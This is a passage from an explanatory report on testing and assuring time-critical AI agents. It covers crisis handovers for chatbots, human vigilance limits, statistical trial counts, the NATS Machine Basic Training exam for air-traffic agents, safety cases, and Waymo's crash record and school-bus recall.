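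The device should therefore tell the patient to seek urgent care straight away, and also send the alert. If the alert needs a clinician within an hour, someone has to be on duty, and the system has to pass the alert to someone else if the first person doesn't acknowledge it. If three people in turn are each given ten minutes to respond and none does, half an hour passes before a fourth is alerted.

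Too many alerts also slow people down. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses' responses to monitor alarms at a US children's hospital. About 99% of the alarms on an ordinary ward needed no action, and nurses responded more slowly the more of these they had received in the previous two hours. US hospitals reported 98 serious alarm-related incidents to their accrediting body, the Joint Commission, between 2009 and mid-2012, and 80 of the patients died.

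Trials of home monitoring for heart failure suggest that it works better when staff are always on duty to respond. In the American Tele-HF trial (2010), 1,653 patients either reported their symptoms and weight to an automated telephone system, which clinicians checked on weekdays, or received usual care. About half of each group died or returned to hospital within six months. In the German TIM-HF2 trial (2018), a medical centre followed patients' daily measurements around the clock. Monitored patients had 7.9 deaths per 100 patients a year, compared with 11.3 under usual care. The trials also differed in their patients and equipment, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of round-the-clock staffing.

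### From a chatbot to crisis help

The crisis referral that New York and California require of some chatbots works only if the agent recognises the danger and shows the number, the user decides to call, and someone answers. Deciding to call is the hardest step, and the user may be the person least able to act.

Chatbots still don't reliably recognize suicidal risk. In 2025, Pichowicz and colleagues sent 29 mental health and general chatbots messages that expressed increasing suicidal risk. None met the full criteria for an adequate response, and 14 were inadequate even by looser criteria. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't assume so without testing the whole product.

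A detector can save time when staff are waiting for its alerts. Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) built one for a US telehealth company and ran it on 102,471 patient messages in a month. It caught 98% of the messages about a possible crisis, and two-thirds of those it flagged were genuine. The typical time until a crisis specialist assessed a message fell from nine hours to between 8 and 13 minutes, which is still too slow for people who act within five minutes of deciding to.

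Few general chatbots have such staff, partly because so many users would need them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A million a week is about 100 a minute. If each person needed 20 minutes with a trained staff member, 2,000 staff would have to be on duty at all times, even without false alarms or busier periods.

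The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm but nobody intervened. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, because an agent can keep referring a user to help indefinitely without any person taking over. A developer should count a handover as complete only when someone has joined the conversation or answered the call, and the agent should keep talking with the user until then.

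### Whether a person is a safeguard at all

Many rules treat human oversight as a protection in itself. Critics answer that people are poor at watching a system that rarely fails. In experiments that Mackworth published in 1948, people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed noticeably more of them after half an hour. In 1983, Bainbridge added that automation deprives people of the practice they need but leaves them the hardest cases. The operator in the Tempe crash faced both problems, because the car usually drove well and then gave only 0.2 seconds' notice.

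Alerts that use sound and vibration speed up responses, and monitoring a driver's gaze keeps eyes on the road, but a driver who is watching the road can still fail to act. In a test-track study that Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 76 people supervised a car that steered and braked very reliably until it failed to react to an obstacle. Twenty-one of them crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle, so gaze monitoring alone would have classed them as attentive. Many had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

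Another reply is to use trained staff. Controllers and pilots practise for emergencies, work limited shifts and know who has authority, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that preparing and training drivers is a better investment than new kinds of alarm. But training can't remove the limits on attention or enlarge the team. Even if Waymo's staff knew exactly what to do at a dark signal, hundreds of cars could still be left waiting.

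Rushby takes the most radical position, that automation should "never give up" the way the autopilot did on Air France flight 447. Human pilots say "your airplane" and "my airplane" when they hand over control, so that someone is always flying, and automation should do at least as much. But an agent that waits for the person to accept control has to keep flying until they do, so it must be able to handle the difficult situation itself.

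The takeover data support this position for driving. A person can still choose a route, take over before a motorway exit or free a stationary car, because the agent stays safe if nobody responds. When a hazard leaves only a few seconds to react, the slowest drivers will respond too late however good the alarm is. Developers can test whether an agent depends on a timely response by running every handover scenario with no human response and treating any resulting harm as a fault in the agent.

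A coaching agent would fail that test in a crisis, because it has no safe fallback comparable to a car stopping on the hard shoulder. It can't treat a heart attack or keep a suicidal user safe by itself. If the developer can't get a person to the user in time, better software won't solve the problem, and the developer should not present the product as a source of help in an emergency.

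## Testing the agent and making the safety case

Before release, an agent should pass many tests, including tests of what it does at each handover if nobody answers. Developers usually start testing where a failure can harm no one and move towards real use as the results allow. Tests cover only the situations developers can produce, so the safety case must include an argument that the results apply to the situations the agent will meet.

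### From simulation to limited service

| Stage | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the agent decides in thousands of rare situations | Real delays, if the simulator waits for the agent |
| Injected faults and delays | Whether the monitor and fallback act in time when something goes wrong | How often such faults occur, and faults nobody thought of |
| Closed track or laboratory | The response time of the whole machine, including brakes or motors | Rare events, because each run takes minutes |
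| Running beside a person without control | Response times with live data and a real workload | What would have happened if the agent had acted |
| Limited service | The agent's effect on real people and traffic | Harms too rare for a small fleet or a few patients |

A developer can put a car through 10,000 near misses in a night only in simulation. But some simulators pause whenever a step runs late, as the one used for the paired fast and slow driving models did, so a late decision does no harm. The simulated world has to keep moving if the test is to cover timing. The agent also has to run on the computer it will use in service, with all that computer's other programs running.

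Testers choose how often each situation occurs in a simulation, so they have to weight the failures by how often each situation occurs in the real world. Suppose an agent driving a car hits the pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 simulated cases in which someone steps into the road, and people step into the road once every 10,000 miles. The agent would then have one collision every 10 million miles. In a district full of bars, where people might step into the road once every 1,000 miles, it would have one every million miles.

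Injecting delays finds faults that ordinary tests would probably miss. If a fault appears only when a message arrives in one millisecond of each second, a test with random timing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it. A tester who deliberately shifts the message can try all 1,000 milliseconds in turn. Very small timing faults can have serious effects. NATS traced a disruption of British air traffic to one, according to *NATS report reveals one-millisecond software defect behind September air traffic chaos* (Harding, 2026).

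For a rehabilitation device, the laboratory stage might use a motorised artificial knee that stiffens without warning, so that testers can measure whether the device yields within its 35-millisecond deadline without risking anyone's joint. Tests with healthy volunteers can follow, although they can't produce a real spasm on request. A coaching service needs testers who send crisis messages at 3 a.m. on a public holiday, when the fewest staff are on duty, and time how long a staff member takes to join the conversation.

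In the first stage with live data, often called shadow mode, the agent runs alongside a person but has no control. This limits the test because the agent's choices have no consequences. For example, if an air traffic agent would have turned an aircraft left but the controller tells it to descend, the traffic no longer matches the agent's plan, and nobody can observe whether the turn would have worked.

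Live data can also arrive late or not at all. The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* points out that a radar gap or an outdated flight plan could make an agent's advice unreliable with no obvious sign to the agent or the controller. It also leaves open who would have authority to stop a trial. A developer should settle both points before limited service begins.

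### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent meets its deadline in all of n trials. If it really missed deadlines with probability p, the chance of seeing no miss would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. To show with 95% confidence that the agent misses fewer than 1 deadline in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a miss. If the agent misses one deadline, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no further miss. A developer who fixes the fault instead has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested different software.

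Software that decides ten times a second makes 30,000 decisions in 50 minutes, but missing the deadline for 1 in 10,000 would still mean a late decision every 17 minutes. To show that the agent misses no more than one deadline in 1,000 hours, the developer needs to run it for 3,000 hours without a miss. Timing tests don't need a road, so 100 copies of the computer on a bench could complete a combined 3,000 hours of testing in 30 hours.

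The formula assumes independent trials that resemble real use. Decisions a tenth of a second apart share the same street, weather and chip temperature, so 50 minutes of driving may amount to only a handful of independent trials. If slow runs happen only at crowded junctions in heavy rain, testing a million decisions on an empty motorway will not find any. Replaying one recording on a hundred computers tests for differences between the computers but adds no new scenes.

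### Why road mileage can't settle rare harms

American roads have a little more than one death per 100 million miles driven. By the same formula, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below one per 100 million. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation in 2016 with a slightly higher target rate and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

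A large fleet can collect the required miles sooner, but its software may change many times before it does. Miles driven with an old version count as evidence for the new one only if the developer can argue that the change didn't matter. The total also mixes easy miles with hard ones, and collecting them exposes the public to the risk that the developer is trying to rule out.

For some agents, experience in service can provide very little evidence that they are safe. A coaching service that encounters two heart attacks a year would need 1,500 years to collect 3,000 of them. For rare harms, a developer has to rely on near misses, tests of separate parts, and judgements about whether the way the agent works leaves a margin for error.

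### Examining an agent like a trainee controller

Air traffic control has long relied on such judgements, because trainees must be assessed before they are in a position to cause a collision. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, adapted the trainees' examination for software. Carvell and colleagues describe the result, Machine Basic Training.

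NATS trainees take a five-month basic course, with classroom teaching and about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication and human factors. The Bluebird team held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which of the course's 39 practical objectives to apply to agents. It kept every subject except communication and human factors. Agents send instructions through a software interface, so the examination doesn't test whether they could manage a busy radio channel in time.

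Developers can run their agents on about 30 practice exercises as often as they like. The examination uses three other 30-minute exercises, which the team keeps hidden. An instructor watches each run, grades each subject on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes down the reasons. A certified assessor then reads the three reports and decides whether each subject is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. An agent is unlikely to fail for a small, isolated error but may fail for a pattern of errors, and it must be satisfactory in every subject to pass.

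To test whether instructors agree, the team showed them 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors graded each run independently. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59 and a Kendall's W, another measure of agreement, of 0.64, where 1 on either scale would mean identical rankings. The agreement was far above chance and about as good for agents as for people. Carvell and colleagues call it strong, but one instructor's grade could still mislead, which is a good reason to have an assessor.

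The first two candidates were prototypes. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, while Falcon repeatedly adjusts the planned route of each aircraft and keeps the better versions. The assessor graded them as follows:

| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four subjects |
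| Hawk, August 2025 | Coordination, planning and controlling | Safety |

In January, three of Hawk's aircraft failed to reach the height agreed with the next sector. The developers changed Hawk's rules so that it spotted conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner, and in August every aircraft left the sector at the agreed height. If the August exercises were the same as those in January, part of the improvement may come from feedback on those particular exercises.

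Neither agent let two aircraft get too close, yet both failed on safety. They often relied on a later instruction to keep aircraft apart, a practice the basic course teaches controllers to avoid. For Hawk, the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

Ninety minutes without a loss of separation shows only that such losses occur less than about twice an hour, and a rate of two an hour would be disastrous in real airspace. In the same kind of examination, the assessor found seven faults in Hawk's technique. One of them might cause an accident, but it could take years to happen.

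The first trials also exposed a problem with timing. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the instructor. The agent then responded quickly but sometimes struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blames a lack of processing power, not the agent's method, and planned to improve the code and test it again. Still, the agent can't do the job until it can plan well in the time available.

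Other trials are at an earlier stage. Kent and colleagues plan to give Agent Mallard the same examination but have not reported a result. Karp and Iannotta describe a rehearsal, using recorded flights, in which an agent controlled the airspace from 20,000 to 30,000 feet above London and human controllers handled the sector above it. The Turing Institute called the results "promising".

The next planned step was a shadow trial in 2026. An agent would receive live data about real flights and send instructions to simulated copies of them, so that researchers could compare its work with that of the controllers on duty. Data would flow only one way, so the agent couldn't affect real traffic. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) still describe the trial as an aim and the live data connection as under development.

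### Checking the simulator

An examination in a simulator means little if the simulated aircraft fly differently from those the exercises were written for. To check for such differences, Carvell and colleagues used the Bluebird simulator to replay instructions that trainees had given on the college's own simulators between November 2024 and June 2025. On average, the aircraft's positions differed from those in the original runs by about a quarter of a nautical mile or less, and their heights by 10 to 37 feet.

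Instructors suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, half the required separation, because smaller differences would probably not create or remove a conflict. In the three examination exercises, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft stayed within these limits. The team checked the remaining aircraft by hand.

This comparison shows that one simulator matches another, which is enough for a fair examination but not for predicting real flights. Keane and colleagues are building a separate argument for that use. They distinguish accuracy, or how closely the simulator matches recorded data, from fidelity, or how realistically it represents the airspace. A simulator could predict flight paths accurately and still lack fidelity if it left out pilots mishearing instructions. They don't yet claim to have shown that their simulator is good enough, and call the argument a map of the evidence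 they need.

Real data has limits too. The radar data that Keane and colleagues use arrives every six seconds, so an aircraft that starts to climb just after one update may look level for almost six seconds. A developer has to include that delay in the agent's time budget.

The UN driving rules take a similar approach to simulators. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a June 2026 amendment requires manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and identify its limitations.

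### One branch of a safety case

A safety case connects test results to a claim about real use. It usually consists of a main claim, the context in which it applies, more specific supporting claims, the evidence for each, and the assumptions behind them.

Take the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h and a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. The main claim is that the car starts braking before the last moment at which it can still stop. Its branch of the safety case might look like this:

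| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking can wait 1.2 seconds | Stopping distances on a track, with worn tyres and a full load | The road allows braking at 7 m/s², and the car keeps to 50 km/h |
| The car detects the pedestrian within 0.4 seconds | Track runs with dummies, and recorded street scenes | The tests resemble the pedestrians the car will meet |
| The software decides to brake within 0.2 seconds | Worst-case execution times, a scheduling proof and timed runs under full load | No later update adds to the load |
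| The brakes reach full force within 0.25 seconds | Measurements with hot and worn brakes | Maintenance keeps them in that condition |
| If the decision is late, a monitor brakes within the 0.3-second reserve | Injected delays at every step | The monitor doesn't fail for the same reason |

The whole branch is less certain than any single row. If the developer has 95% confidence in each of the five subclaims, the confidence that all of them hold could be as low as 75%. To reach 95% for the whole branch, the developer can aim for 99% in each row. The upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure then rises from 3/n to 4.6/n, so showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 46,000 failure-free trials instead of 30,000.

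A critic should concentrate on detection. At Tempe, the radar detected the woman in time, but the software took more than four seconds to recognise the danger, so perfect evidence for every other row would not have helped her. To show that the car detects at least 999 in 1,000 pedestrians in time, the developer would need 3,000 independent encounters. At ten minutes per track run, these would take 500 hours and would probably use the same few dummies, which might not resemble a child in a Halloween costume or someone lying in the road.

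The best reply is to make the claim depend less on recognition. The car could brake for any solid object in its path, however the software classifies it, and slow down wherever it can't see far ahead. This would cause more false alarms, and the car could still miss something low or partly hidden. The safety case should state this remaining doubt, and the developer should record how often cars in service take longer than the allowed 0.4 seconds to detect a pedestrian.

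### Guidance on safety cases

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, builds this kind of check into the safety case. It requires measurements called safety performance indicators, such as the share of pedestrians that a car detects late, which would show if a claim stopped being true. The standard, first published in 2020, also lists at length the topics a safety case must address and calls for an independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a required level of safety.

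The University of York has published two more detailed methods. AMLAS (2021) covers a single machine-learned component, such as the pedestrian detector. It has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the developer writes the matching part of the argument and gathers the evidence for it. SACE (2022) covers the complete system in its surroundings, including how the system behaves outside its operating domain. In the pedestrian example, AMLAS would help with the detection row, and SACE would help show that the rows together cover the hazard.

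The UN rules require a safety case consisting of claims, arguments and evidence, Connected Automated Driving reports. Under a European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor could use the claims to choose confirmatory tests. For example, if a manufacturer claimed that its car detects every pedestrian within 0.4 seconds, the assessor could test the car with a pedestrian crouching in the rain. The assessor may run such tests in simulation if the simulation tools can handle them.

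### When a safety case becomes advocacy

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved. In a 2011 paper, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that supports this and overlook evidence that doesn't. She recommended that engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The standard example of a poor safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the actual one had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for some 30 years, and they had treated the work largely as paperwork.

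Supporters of safety cases answer that critics can at least challenge a written argument, whereas the assumptions behind a mileage total or a completed checklist are hidden. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that people writing a safety case also record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and either answer each one or openly accept the remaining risk. One defeater in the pedestrian branch would be "the detector has never seen a person lying down".

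Looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety argument, helps only if someone has an incentive to find them, and the argument's author has little. Calculating a confidence score for the argument doesn't solve this problem either. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for doing so and found that all of them could give implausible results. A better safeguard is probably to pay a separate team to find situations in which the agent acts too late, and to report in the safety case what the team tried and how often it succeeded.

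### Recording what the agent knew

Once the agent is in service, its records must show whether the safety case's claims still hold and let investigators reconstruct a decision. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that a car's recorder can show whether the person or the system was in control, whether a fallback followed its procedure, and when the system braked or signalled.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN rules require the recorder to store images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. If the impact were the trigger, the images would have covered all 5.6 seconds in which the Tempe car's sensors had detected the woman. The Cruise robotaxi came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact, so the images would have missed the last 1.8 seconds of the dragging unless another event had triggered the recorder again.

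To explain an agent's decision, investigators need the sensor data, the software version, the agent's list of objects and predictions, the alternatives it rejected, and the commands it sent, in addition to images. They can then replay the data through the same software and check whether it makes the same choice.

Replaying a decision on an idle computer may reproduce the agent's choice but not its delay. The agent should therefore use synchronised clocks to record when each step started and finished, and also record how busy the processor was. If the camera's clock is 0.2 seconds behind the brakes' clock, a prompt response can look late.

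Some records are too sensitive to keep in full. A coaching agent could store when a crisis message arrived, when the agent responded and when a person joined, and let only a few authorised people read the text.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance. The published reductions imply roughly these totals:

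| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

Chance can't explain such a difference. Even with three serious crashes, the 95% upper limit is about nine, which would still be a reduction of roughly 85%. An independent review by Understanding AI is consistent with this. It looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes when the fleet had driven 96 million miles. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel that had come off rather than a driving error.

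The figures for human drivers are less certain than those for Waymo's cars. They come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrects the figure for all injuries by assuming that 32% go unreported, but it does not correct the other two figures. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves motorways out of the human figures. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record is therefore strong evidence of the cars' safety on those roads, but only weak evidence that they would be safe on a snowy country road.

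For deaths alone, even this distance is barely enough. If 271.3 million miles had passed without a death, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average.

### A defect found after release

Crash figures also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

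This timing fault was unusual because the car moved too soon. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed it. Earlier mileage could not have revealed it either. According to NHTSA, the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, the month before the release that introduced the behaviour.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA reports that the fleet drives two million miles a week, so it drove about 16 million miles between the first known case and the end of the update. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

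The update did not end the problem. In a letter published by NHTSA, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the fix was in place. The cars in some of those five cases may not yet have had the update. Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

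An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly and asked remote staff whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers are a low standard for comparison here. A safety case for the software alone would not have covered this failure, because a person's mistake set the car moving again after the software had stopped it.

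In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

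After 12 citations in about seven weeks of 2025, that is probably a real improvement. But schools close in summer, and a violation is cited only if someone notices it. Waymo could give stronger evidence by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have met and how many they passed. If the cars had met 3,000 in varied conditions with the current software and passed none, the upper bound on the rate of passing them would be about 1 in 1,000.
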